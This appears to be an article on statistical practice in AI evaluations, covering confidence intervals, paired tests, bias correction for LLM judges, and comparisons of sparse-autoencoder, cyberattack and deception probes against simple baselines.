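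Over repeated tests, the usual 95% interval can also contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If the true failure rate is 2% and each test has 50 trials, 36% of tests will have no failures, and the usual interval will contain the true rate in only 64% of tests. The Wilson interval will contain it in 92%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

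Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall in coverage "fairly catastrophic". That is too strong for 100 questions, where the usual 95% intervals miss the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, averaged over all accuracies. But coverage is much worse near 0 and 1, where the failure rates of safety-trained models often lie. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the usual interval becomes safe.

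They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, the Bayesian interval for no failures in 50 trials runs from about 0 to 7.0%. For grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy, scattered around an overall average, had the right coverage. A Bayesian model also did better on the F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is not a simple average.

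However, the design of the simulations favoured the Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that their Bayesian analysis used as its prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals, which is a weaker result than having the right average coverage.

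### The dispute over the bootstrap

Many researchers would use the bootstrap here. To get an interval from 50 scores, it draws many new samples of 50 from those scores, with replacement, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the samples' averages. It needs no formula and works for almost any measure. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages of many scores but accepts it for complicated sampling schemes or measures. According to Arawjo, guidelines for human-computer interaction and software engineering have recommended or suggested the bootstrap without limiting it to large samples.

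Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both advise against using the bootstrap for small samples. If all 50 scores are zero, every resample contains only zeros, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Arawjo ran many simulations to choose default methods for *evalstats*, a free software package for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Some simulations used constructed data, including cases where one method wins nearly every disagreement. Others drew small random samples from real benchmark results. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for pass-or-fail scores.

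| Interval | Constructed data, 15 items | Constructed data, 100 items | Real data, 15 items | Real data, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, one score | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap, one score | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson, one score | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bootstrap, paired difference | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Bonett-Price, paired difference | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

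For pass-or-fail scores, the bootstrap is almost the same as the usual interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but the real data support that limit less strongly than the constructed data do. On real benchmarks, the bootstrap's coverage for paired differences was 93.5% with 50 items and 94.9% with 80. But lopsided comparisons do occur in safety research, such as when a new defence stops nearly every attack that beat the old one. The Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals take no more work, so a small team has little reason to use the bootstrap for pass-or-fail scores.

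The Bonett-Price interval estimates the difference between two methods tested on the same items. It adds two imaginary items, one won by each method, and then applies the ordinary paired formula. Its main drawback is that it is wider than necessary in very small samples, as the coverage of 99.2% suggests.

For these paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the two methods' correlated scores because they found the non-Bayesian intervals they tried too narrow, but Arawjo disagrees. In Arawjo's simulations, the lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7% for the Bonett-Price interval and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. That gap could be due to chance, because each setting had only 300 simulated tests. Stronger evidence for Bonett-Price is that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it relies on 10,000 random draws from the prior, and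 fewer of these draws fit the results as data accumulate. Arawjo offers no tested alternative to the Bayesian models for grouped questions or F1 scores.

### Twelve wins against four

Suppose two probes classify the same 80 transcripts. Probe A alone is right on 12 of them and probe B alone on 4, so A's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher. If the probes were equally accurate, the chance that A would be right on at least 12 of the 16 disagreements is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling this to include results at least this lopsided in B's favor gives an exact p-value of 0.077.

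The mid-p version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends for pass-or-fail scores, counts only half the probability of the observed result. This gives a p-value of 0.049, so the probes now differ significantly at the 5% level.

The exact test is stricter than its threshold, which is the argument for mid-p. With 16 disagreements, a split of 12 to 4 gives an exact p-value of 0.077 and a split of 13 to 3 gives 0.021, and no split gives a value in between. The exact test at the 5% level therefore has a false positive rate of 2.1%. The rate for mid-p is 7.7% with 16 disagreements, but 3.5% with 15 and 4.9% with 17. In Arawjo's constructed data, the average false positive rate was 1.9% for mid-p and 1.0% for the exact test, and mid-p detected 33% of real differences while the exact test detected 28%.

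The Bonett-Price interval for the same data uses 13 wins against 5 on 82 items. The lead becomes 8/82, or 9.8 points, with a standard error of

√((18/82 − (8/82)²)/82) = 5.1 points

The interval runs from −0.2 to 19.7 points. It includes zero, so the default test and default interval in *evalstats* lead to opposite conclusions here.

A team should report a split verdict like this as borderline, with the interval and the p-value from the test it chose in advance. A is probably better, but its lead could be anything from zero to 20 points. The result is also fragile, because if the experts changed their label on one of A's 12 wins, it would become a win for B, and the exact p-value would rise to 0.21 and the mid-p value to 0.14. If this was one of several comparisons, the exact p-value would not pass Holm's correction, and the mid-p value would pass only if every other comparison had already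 passed. The sensible next step is to label more transcripts before replacing one probe with the other.

### Comparing several methods on few items

Arawjo shows how unreliable small comparisons can be, using eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets. A small model sorted 120 tickets with each prompt. Arawjo treated the full results as the truth and drew random samples of 20 tickets. In 43% of the samples, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best on all 120 tickets. Even after a correction for the 28 pairs of prompts, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of samples. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of samples, but they almost never identified even the worst prompt as worse. With 20 tickets and 28 comparisons, the right conclusion is usually that there is no clear winner.

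For the p-values, Arawjo recommends two corrections that are slightly more powerful than Holm's method. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's by using the fact that if methods A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. Once a test has separated one pair among three methods, at most one of the other two pairs can still be equal. Holm's limits for three pairs are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, while Shaffer's are 0.05/3, 0.05 and 0.05. The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples the test items to measure how strongly the comparisons are correlated, and corrects less when the correlation is stronger. It becomes unstable in small samples, so Arawjo prefers Shaffer's procedure below 30 items, or when any method has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures.

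The gain over Holm is small. For pass-or-fail scores, the chance of showing that the best method beats every other was 22.8% with either procedure and 21.9% with Holm, averaged over all settings. It was only 7.8% with the Nemenyi test, so Demšar's method for ranking across datasets is poorly suited to individual pass-or-fail items.

*Evalstats* gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a limit that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. Even 15 items are rarely enough. The exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level, just as the sign test needs six datasets. Two probes that disagree on 14% of transcripts, as in the earlier example, would disagree on about two of 15.

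### Why agreement with humans does not protect a test

All these methods assume that the scores are correct. When an LLM judge assigns the scores, researchers often have people label a small sample and report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If agreement is high, the researchers run their tests on the judge's scores as if people had assigned them.

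Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests, and a judge scores 1,000 answers from each, with different requests for each model. Model A's refusals are long and hedged, and the judge mistakes 5% of them for compliance but makes no other errors. The judge then agrees with humans on 98% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.94, which researchers would call almost perfect. But it puts A's compliance rate at 24% on average and B's at 20%, and about 58% of such studies would find a significant difference using an ordinary test. With 5,000 answers from each model, nearly all would, because more data reduce the standard error but not the bias.

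Measures of agreement reflect how often a judge makes errors, but not whether those errors favour one method. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the risk of a false positive can grow as agreement improves. Random errors add noise that hides a judge's bias from the test, so when there are fewer of them, agreement rises and the same bias is easier to mistake for a real difference between methods. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher kappa reduced the false positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulated judges.

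Real judges can mislead in the same way. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged their scores. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but a test on the judges' scores gave p = 0.0002, mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic. This happened even though the judges' average agreed well with the raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (kappa = 0.66).

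### Correcting the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average on all N items + average of (human − judge) on the n labelled items

Suppose a judge finds that a model complied with 24% of 1,000 harmful requests. People label a random sample of 100 answers and find 21 cases of compliance. The judge counted those 21 plus four that were wrong, so the correction is −4 points and the corrected rate is 20%. Its standard error, including the uncertainty of the correction, is about 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points for the 100 human labels alone. Subtracting the bias and then treating all 1,000 scores as human labels would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too small.

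To compare two methods, people label both methods' outputs on the same randomly chosen items, and the correction applies to the difference between the methods on each item. A later version of PPI also multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has little influence. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, choosing at random each time which essays had human labels, the corrected test was significant in 5.0% of cases.

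The benefit of the judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and a squared correlation between them (ρ²) of 0.4, the effective sample size (n_eff) is 47. The judge scores therefore add only as much precision as 17 more human labels would. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and discarding it below 0.2. Each method needs at least 15 human labels, and preferably 30 or more.

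Several conditions have to hold:

- The team has to choose the labelled items at random. Labelling the easy ones, or the ones where the judge looks wrong, biases the correction.
- It has to refine the judge's instructions on separate data. Otherwise the judge will do unusually well on the labelled items, and the correction will be too small.
- The human labels have to be right. If experts cannot agree on what counts as deception, PPI only makes the judge's average match the opinion of whoever did the labelling.

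Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading. If the judge and humans agree on all 30 labelled items, the estimated bias and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, just as no failures in 50 trials gives an interval of zero width. The judge could still be wrong on almost 10% of items. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each method, with the judge erring once in each direction.

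### TASTE: 60% on 92 pairs

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge AI safety research. Each item in the benchmark is a pair of research proposals, and the model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. They give each model's score an interval of roughly 10 percentage points either way and warn that this makes the models hard to rank.

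Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other 18 models as within two standard deviations of chance. The claim about Fable 5 is doubtful. If its 60% score means 55 correct pairs out of 92, the Wilson interval runs from 49.6% to 69.2%, and an exact test against guessing gives a p-value of about 0.08. Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 were guessing independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Models tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers that average, but picking the top scorer still explains part of Fable 5's lead over chance.

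The pairs are not independent either. They come from only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of these proposals may get several answers wrong. On average, each pair shares a proposal with at least five others. If results on such pairs had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance would be at least 50% larger, and the interval would extend about 12 points either way. Baig and colleagues list the small number of pairs and their limited independence as limitations.

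Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill comes from the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, where it scored 69%, with an interval of 58% to 78%. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. That explanation is plausible, but 18 pairs are too few to confirm it. The gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is better supported. Their scores differ by 17 points, with an interval of about 4 to 30 if the scores are treated as separate samples.

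The lowest of the 19 models scored about 41%, which is not significantly worse than guessing. At the 5% level, any score from 37 to 55 right answers out of 92 is compatible with guessing, so a model has to score 39% or less to be significantly below chance. This threshold does not account for the shared proposals or the number of models tested. Showing that another model is worse than Fable 5 would require a paired comparison. If the two models disagreed on 40% of the pairs, the gap between their scores would have to be at least about 13 points to be significant.

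A larger benchmark can narrow the intervals, but only if its labels are easy to obtain. In *Tampered ML*, which shares two authors with *TASTE*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and edited a flaw into a copy of each. This gave 1,858 pairs in which the better version was known in advance, without collecting expert preferences. The best reported score, 77.9% for Claude Opus 5, has a sampling error of about 2 points either way. But people who checked a sample of the pairs judged an estimated 86% to be valid, with an interval of 81% to 91%. With nearly 2,000 pairs, faulty items add more uncertainty than the limited sample size does.

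## 2025 to 2026: probes and sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

If a sparse autoencoder's features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples than one that uses thousands of raw activations. Since 2025, several teams have compared such probes with simpler methods. Their conclusions have depended less on which significance test they used than on how much effort they put into the simpler methods and which data they used to choose the best method.

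### 113 datasets and five ordinary classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The baselines were five ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training data.

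They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest validation AUC, and only then looks at its test score. They did this twice for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The difference between the two test scores is what SAE probes add to the other methods.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. The choice stays the same on the other 99 tasks, so the whole loss comes from those 14. A likely reason is noise in the validation scores. With 1,024 examples, the fifth used for validation is about 205, and an AUC of 0.90 measured on that many has a standard error of about 2 points, so a slightly worse probe will sometimes score highest by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that offering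 several SAE probes at once makes this more likely, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage.

Choosing by test score would have had the opposite bias. Suppose six SAE probes and one baseline were equally good and made independent errors. The best of the six SAE test scores would beat the baseline on six tasks out of seven, making SAEs look far superior. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this bias as a reason for their rule. But in their data, the best SAE probe still trailed the best baseline when they compared test scores directly, so the negative result does not depend on the rule.

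They also acknowledge using average test scores to choose which SAEs and how many features to study. This leak favours the SAE probes, which still did worse than the baselines. But the researchers took activations from layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have helped the baselines.

SAEs might still be useful when data are poor, so the study included four harder conditions.

| Condition | What varied | How they compared |
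|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Best method on validation data, with and without SAEs |
| Unequal classes | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | The same |
| Wrong labels | 11 error rates, from 0 to 50% | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Unfamiliar text | 8 altered datasets, 300 test examples each | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so choosing by validation score would make little sense. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar text. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

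The 113 tasks come from 27 sources, and two earlier studies supplied 53 of them, including separate tasks for Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. The tasks are not independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as if they were will be too narrow. This matters little for the conclusion that SAE probes have no large advantage, but it would matter for a claim that they are worse by a fraction of a point.

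### Two results that a better control removed

An earlier study of one dataset about bioweapons found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text instead of the value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the baseline use all the tokens, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

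These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. Even if all the changes went against the SAE, the exact p-value for a drop from nine wins to four is 0.06. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the SAE probe won on at most a fifth of the datasets in every version of the comparison.

The second apparent success involved a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the majority label much more often than logistic regression did. But with only two possible labels, a classifier matches the majority label there exactly when it contradicts the original one. A probe that has learned the faulty labels well will therefore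 do badly on these sentences, while random guessing would score 50%. On the full set, the SAE feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

Other researchers have reported that SAE classifiers beat their baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these findings need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in features, treatment of tokens, classifier and baseline. Since all four vary at once, it is also unclear which difference produced the better result.

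### AxBench and a reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that it brings up the concept. The study used 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote the example texts. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

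To score steering, an LLM judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The table shows averages over the four places.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
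| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with an automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is one of the simplest probes. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the first SAE method by 25 points, but it had 144 labelled examples, while the SAE method relied on a language model's description of each feature. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to choose the SAE feature, about 90% of the gap disappeared. The remaining 2.5 points are better evidence of how the methods themselves compare. Counting words did about as well as the improved SAE method, which means much of the test did not require access to the model's activations.

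The small test sets matter less because the results are averaged over 500 concepts. An AUC of 0.94 on 72 examples has a standard error of about 3 points, which averaging would reduce to about 0.13 points if the concepts were independent. They are not fully independent because they share negative examples. Wu and colleagues used paired t-tests and found no significant difference between the three best detectors.

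Steering also requires choosing a strength. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best, and scored it on five other instructions. Using separate instructions for scoring prevents selection bias, but a choice based on only five instructions will often miss the best strength. Prompting doesn't have this problem because it has no strength to choose. Poorly chosen strengths could explain some of the gap between 0.894 and 0.165, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

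In reply, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the automatic labels had made the comparison unfair to SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", then chose a steering strength for each feature by repeated cross-validation over 20 instructions. They developed the method using only layer 32 of the model and kept layer 17 for the final test. SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several of the forums they used, but remained behind prompting.

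The comparison with prompting is sound because both methods were tested with the same concepts and instructions. The comparison with LoRA is much weaker because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts, instead of running LoRA on their own. They also filtered out features that rated poorly on a measure of steering ability, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each forum, so they tested SAEs on concepts that SAEs handle well. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that they were easier for every method. The study shows that better labels improve SAE steering, but not that SAEs match fine-tuning.

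### A positive result with stronger controls

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) makes a more convincing case for SAEs on a different task, matching symbols that mean the same thing in different languages for computer-checked mathematics. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right match comes first in the list, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. For matching from Lean 4 to Isabelle, two such languages, SAE features weighted toward rare ones scored 0.961, and plain activations scored 0.912.

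The researchers then strengthened the baseline by rescaling the activations in several ways. The best version reached 0.946, which cut the SAE's lead by about two thirds, to 1.5 points. That figure is conservative because the comparison uses the highest of several baseline scores.

They also replaced the trained SAE with a random dictionary, to check whether sparsity and the weighting of rare features were enough on their own to produce the result. They planned these controls only after seeing the main results, but they wrote down the criterion for success before running this one, so they could not adjust it afterwards. The SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They concluded that the learned features were responsible for the result.

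Comparing one SAE design with another is harder because the differences are smaller. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reused their 113 tasks and trained each SAE with five seeds, after fixing the sparsity in a pilot run with a separate seed. The average score across tasks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points between seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, two designs with five seeds each must differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be significant. Scores on one part of another benchmark, which tests whether features separate a thing's attributes, varied by about 2 points between seeds, so two designs would have to differ by about 3 points there.

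Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, say that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to detect small improvements. They instead generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so they can check each SAE feature against the known ones. No SAE design they tested performed perfectly, and SAE features made poor probes, as they do on real language models. Because they built the data to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, neither noisy labels nor an unsuitable language model can explain this shortfall.

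### The best of 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error, and reported its error on separate test data. The error is a weighted average over nine test sets and heavily penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic. Three of the designs show the effect of choosing a seed.

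| Design | Median seed on validation data | Best seed on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention probe, an older design | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| The new design they selected | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

With seeds chosen on validation data, the new design beats the attention probe by 0.9 points. If the researchers had chosen seeds by test score, the attention probe would have won by 0.4 points. The attention probe's results vary more between seeds, so its best result from 100 seeds is further from its typical result.

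Across ten designs, choosing the best seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, with a median of 0.3. Moving from the linear probe to the best new design lowered the error by nearly 4 points. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than 13 times as much as the seed. They use the median seed effect for that ratio, which is about five if calculated with the average.

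Tuning may also explain part of the design effect. On datasets from the SAE study, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues had trained, although both are linear classifiers on the same language model. Kramár and colleagues explain that they had tuned the learning rate and other training settings for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. If the linear probe in the cyberattack study had the same problem, its 6.2% error reflects those settings as much as the linear design.

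The researchers checked their ranking with a bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds of each design, picked the seed with the lowest validation error each time, and counted how often one design's pick had a lower test error than another's. The selected design beat the linear probes in every resample and the attention probe in more than 99.6%. Another new design, which combines the tokens differently, beat the attention probe in a little over 91%. The paper also calls that result significant, although it falls short of the usual 95%. Comparisons between the best new designs gave frequencies close to 50%, so none was clearly ahead.

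A frequency of 99.6% means that the ranking would very probably hold for another 100 seeds with the same training data and test prompts. The resampling doesn't account for chance in which prompts ended up in the training, validation and test sets, and it can't detect a badly tuned baseline. The error bars in the paper's main chart are also incomplete. They cover only the choice of seed for probes and only the finite test set for language models, so bars side by side represent different kinds of uncertainty.

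If applied to the probes, the formula that Kramár and colleagues use for the language models gives the selected design a standard error of about 0.2 points from the test set alone. That design's lead of 0.9 points over the attention probe is about four times the standard error of the difference, so the result is well supported. The order of the best new designs is uncertain, because their errors are 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. One false alarm among the 812 long harmless prompts adds 0.05 points, so the gap between the first and the last is equivalent to fewer than three false alarms. One of these designs also has an unfair advantage, because the automated search that found it (Google's AlphaEvolve) received feedback from some long prompts of a kind meant only for testing.

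The weights are another choice that affects the ranking. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a lower weight, and the researchers changed it because the probes missed too many. Under the old weights, the attention probe's error was 0.94%, the selected design's was 0.88% and AlphaEvolve's was 0.96%, so one of the new designs was slightly worse than the old one. (The published totals also correspond to a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 stated in the paper.)

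Some recent papers are clearer about what their intervals cover. *ISBC* (2026), which presents a way to turn text into readable binary codes, explains that most of its intervals treat the trained model, classifier and data split as fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages over five SAE seeds and calculates intervals by resampling test examples. It also removes test texts that appear in the training data and selects features separately within each training fold. A team can resample seeds and test examples together to account for variation from both.

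### 10,000 tokens from 50 responses

Resampling test examples works only if the examples are independent, and tokens from the same response are not. A small experiment with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, shows how strong the dependence can be. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions, and its layer-10 activations at every token provide more than 10,000 examples. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, logistic regression identifies which of the 50 responses a token came from with over 90% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, does so with 65% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing.

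Suppose a team wants a probe that predicts, from a single token, whether the model's final answer will be correct. Every token in a response has the same label. If the team assigns tokens to folds at random, nearly every response will have tokens in both the training and the test data. The probe can then match test tokens to responses in the training data and output those responses' labels, without learning anything about correctness. If it matches 90% of the test tokens correctly and performs at chance on the rest, its accuracy will be 95%, even when the labels are random.

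Grouped cross-validation prevents this by assigning whole responses to folds. With 50 responses and five folds, the probe trains on all the tokens of 40 responses and is tested on the other ten, so it can't score well by recognising responses it saw in training. Responses that answer the same question should also go in the same fold.

Grouping corrects the evaluation but not the training. The probe can still fit peculiarities of the 40 responses, and adding more tokens from each response may worsen this. A simple alternative is to use one token per response, or the average over its tokens.

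The standard error needs a separate correction. If a probe is right on 70% of 10,000 tokens, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But if those tokens come from 50 responses of 200 tokens each, and the results for any two tokens in the same response have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 3.6 points. To compare two probes, the team can average the difference between them within each response and run a paired test on the 50 averages. If the averages come from cross-validation, the test also has to allow for overlapping training sets, as the corrected t-test does.

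Shuffling the labels reveals this leak only if the team shuffles them between responses, so that all tokens in a response still share a label. With ordinary folds, the probe will then still score far above 50%. If the team shuffles the labels token by token, the tokens in a response no longer share a label that the probe could learn, and accuracy drops to about 50% even though the folds are still faulty.

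The same dependence exists between whole prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested on 17,108 jailbreak prompts, which were made by applying a list of known tricks to fewer than a thousand attack requests. A probe that misses one request may also miss many of its variants, so the number of requests is a better guide than the number of prompts to how precise the results are.

### Comparing deception probes

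Researchers who compare deception probes often train on one kind of text and test on another. This rules out the simplest form of leakage, but information about the test data can still leak through the choice of probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained on simple factual statements and tested on ten datasets of more realistic deception. To select the probe with the best average performance, they set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from each of three test datasets and excluded them from evaluation. The reported score is therefore not inflated by selecting and evaluating on the same samples, although the probe was still selected using data from three of the ten datasets, which gives it some advantage.

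The choice of probe is noisy because an AUC of 0.80 on 50 such samples has a standard error of about 6 points, and the average of three such AUCs has a standard error of nearly 4 points. With many probes to choose from, the chosen one is unlikely to be the best.

They also report the best probe for each dataset, which they call an oracle because they choose it on the evaluation data. The oracle's score is an upper limit, not an estimate of what a user could achieve. The gap between the oracle and the single chosen probe therefore overstates the benefit of a specialised probe for each kind of deception. Choosing the probe on half of each dataset and scoring it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

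*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a split of this sort to obtain a reference score. It trains a new probe on one half of each evaluation dataset and tests it on the other half. The score indicates how well a linear probe can do when it has labelled examples from the same dataset. However, the score will be too high if both halves contain responses to the same scenario.

Using the same training settings for every probe can also make a comparison misleading, because the settings may suit one design better than another, as happened with the weak linear probe in the Gemini study. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains four probe designs to detect sabotage and deception, using the same objective and optimisation settings for all four and choosing checkpoints by validation error. It would be fairer to tune each design separately with the same search budget.

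*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on a new dataset in which models play characters with false beliefs about the world. All eight probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The largest training set has 129,776 responses, while one of the other probes was trained on individual tokens. Such a comparison can help a user choose among finished probes, but it cannot show which training method is best because the amount of data, its content and the choice of tokens all vary at once.

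The choice of measure also affects how precise the estimate is. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces a well-known deception probe, reports both the AUC and the share of deceptive examples caught when the probe raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones. The second measure is closer to how a company would use a probe, but it is much noisier. With 200 honest responses, the two that look most deceptive determine the threshold, so one unusual response can change the result considerably. The study also tests probes on pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one dishonest, so resampling should keep each pair together.

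Even precise scores on familiar data may not predict much about performance in new situations. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of probe both scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. When the probes were trained on a mixture of other datasets, one kind scored 0.46 and the other 0.17.

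An untrained baseline, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 throughout. Only one of the 11 trained methods beat it on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.59 in the mildest of four tests. Each score is an average over three test datasets, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be chance. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers on such probes and found that 46% had left out strong untrained baselines and 61% had left out strong trained ones.

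## 2025 to 2026: how much discovered circuits vary

Unlike a comparison of probes, which produces a score, circuit discovery produces a list of the connections in a model that carry out some behaviour. Researchers seldom report error bars for this list, although a different set of prompts could have produced a different one.

A standard example of a behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". To find the responsible circuit, most methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process information at one word. An edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges. Researchers score an edge by running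 the model on a clean prompt while giving that edge its value from a corrupted prompt, which no longer points to the right answer. They keep the edges with the largest average scores and check how well those edges alone reproduce the behaviour.

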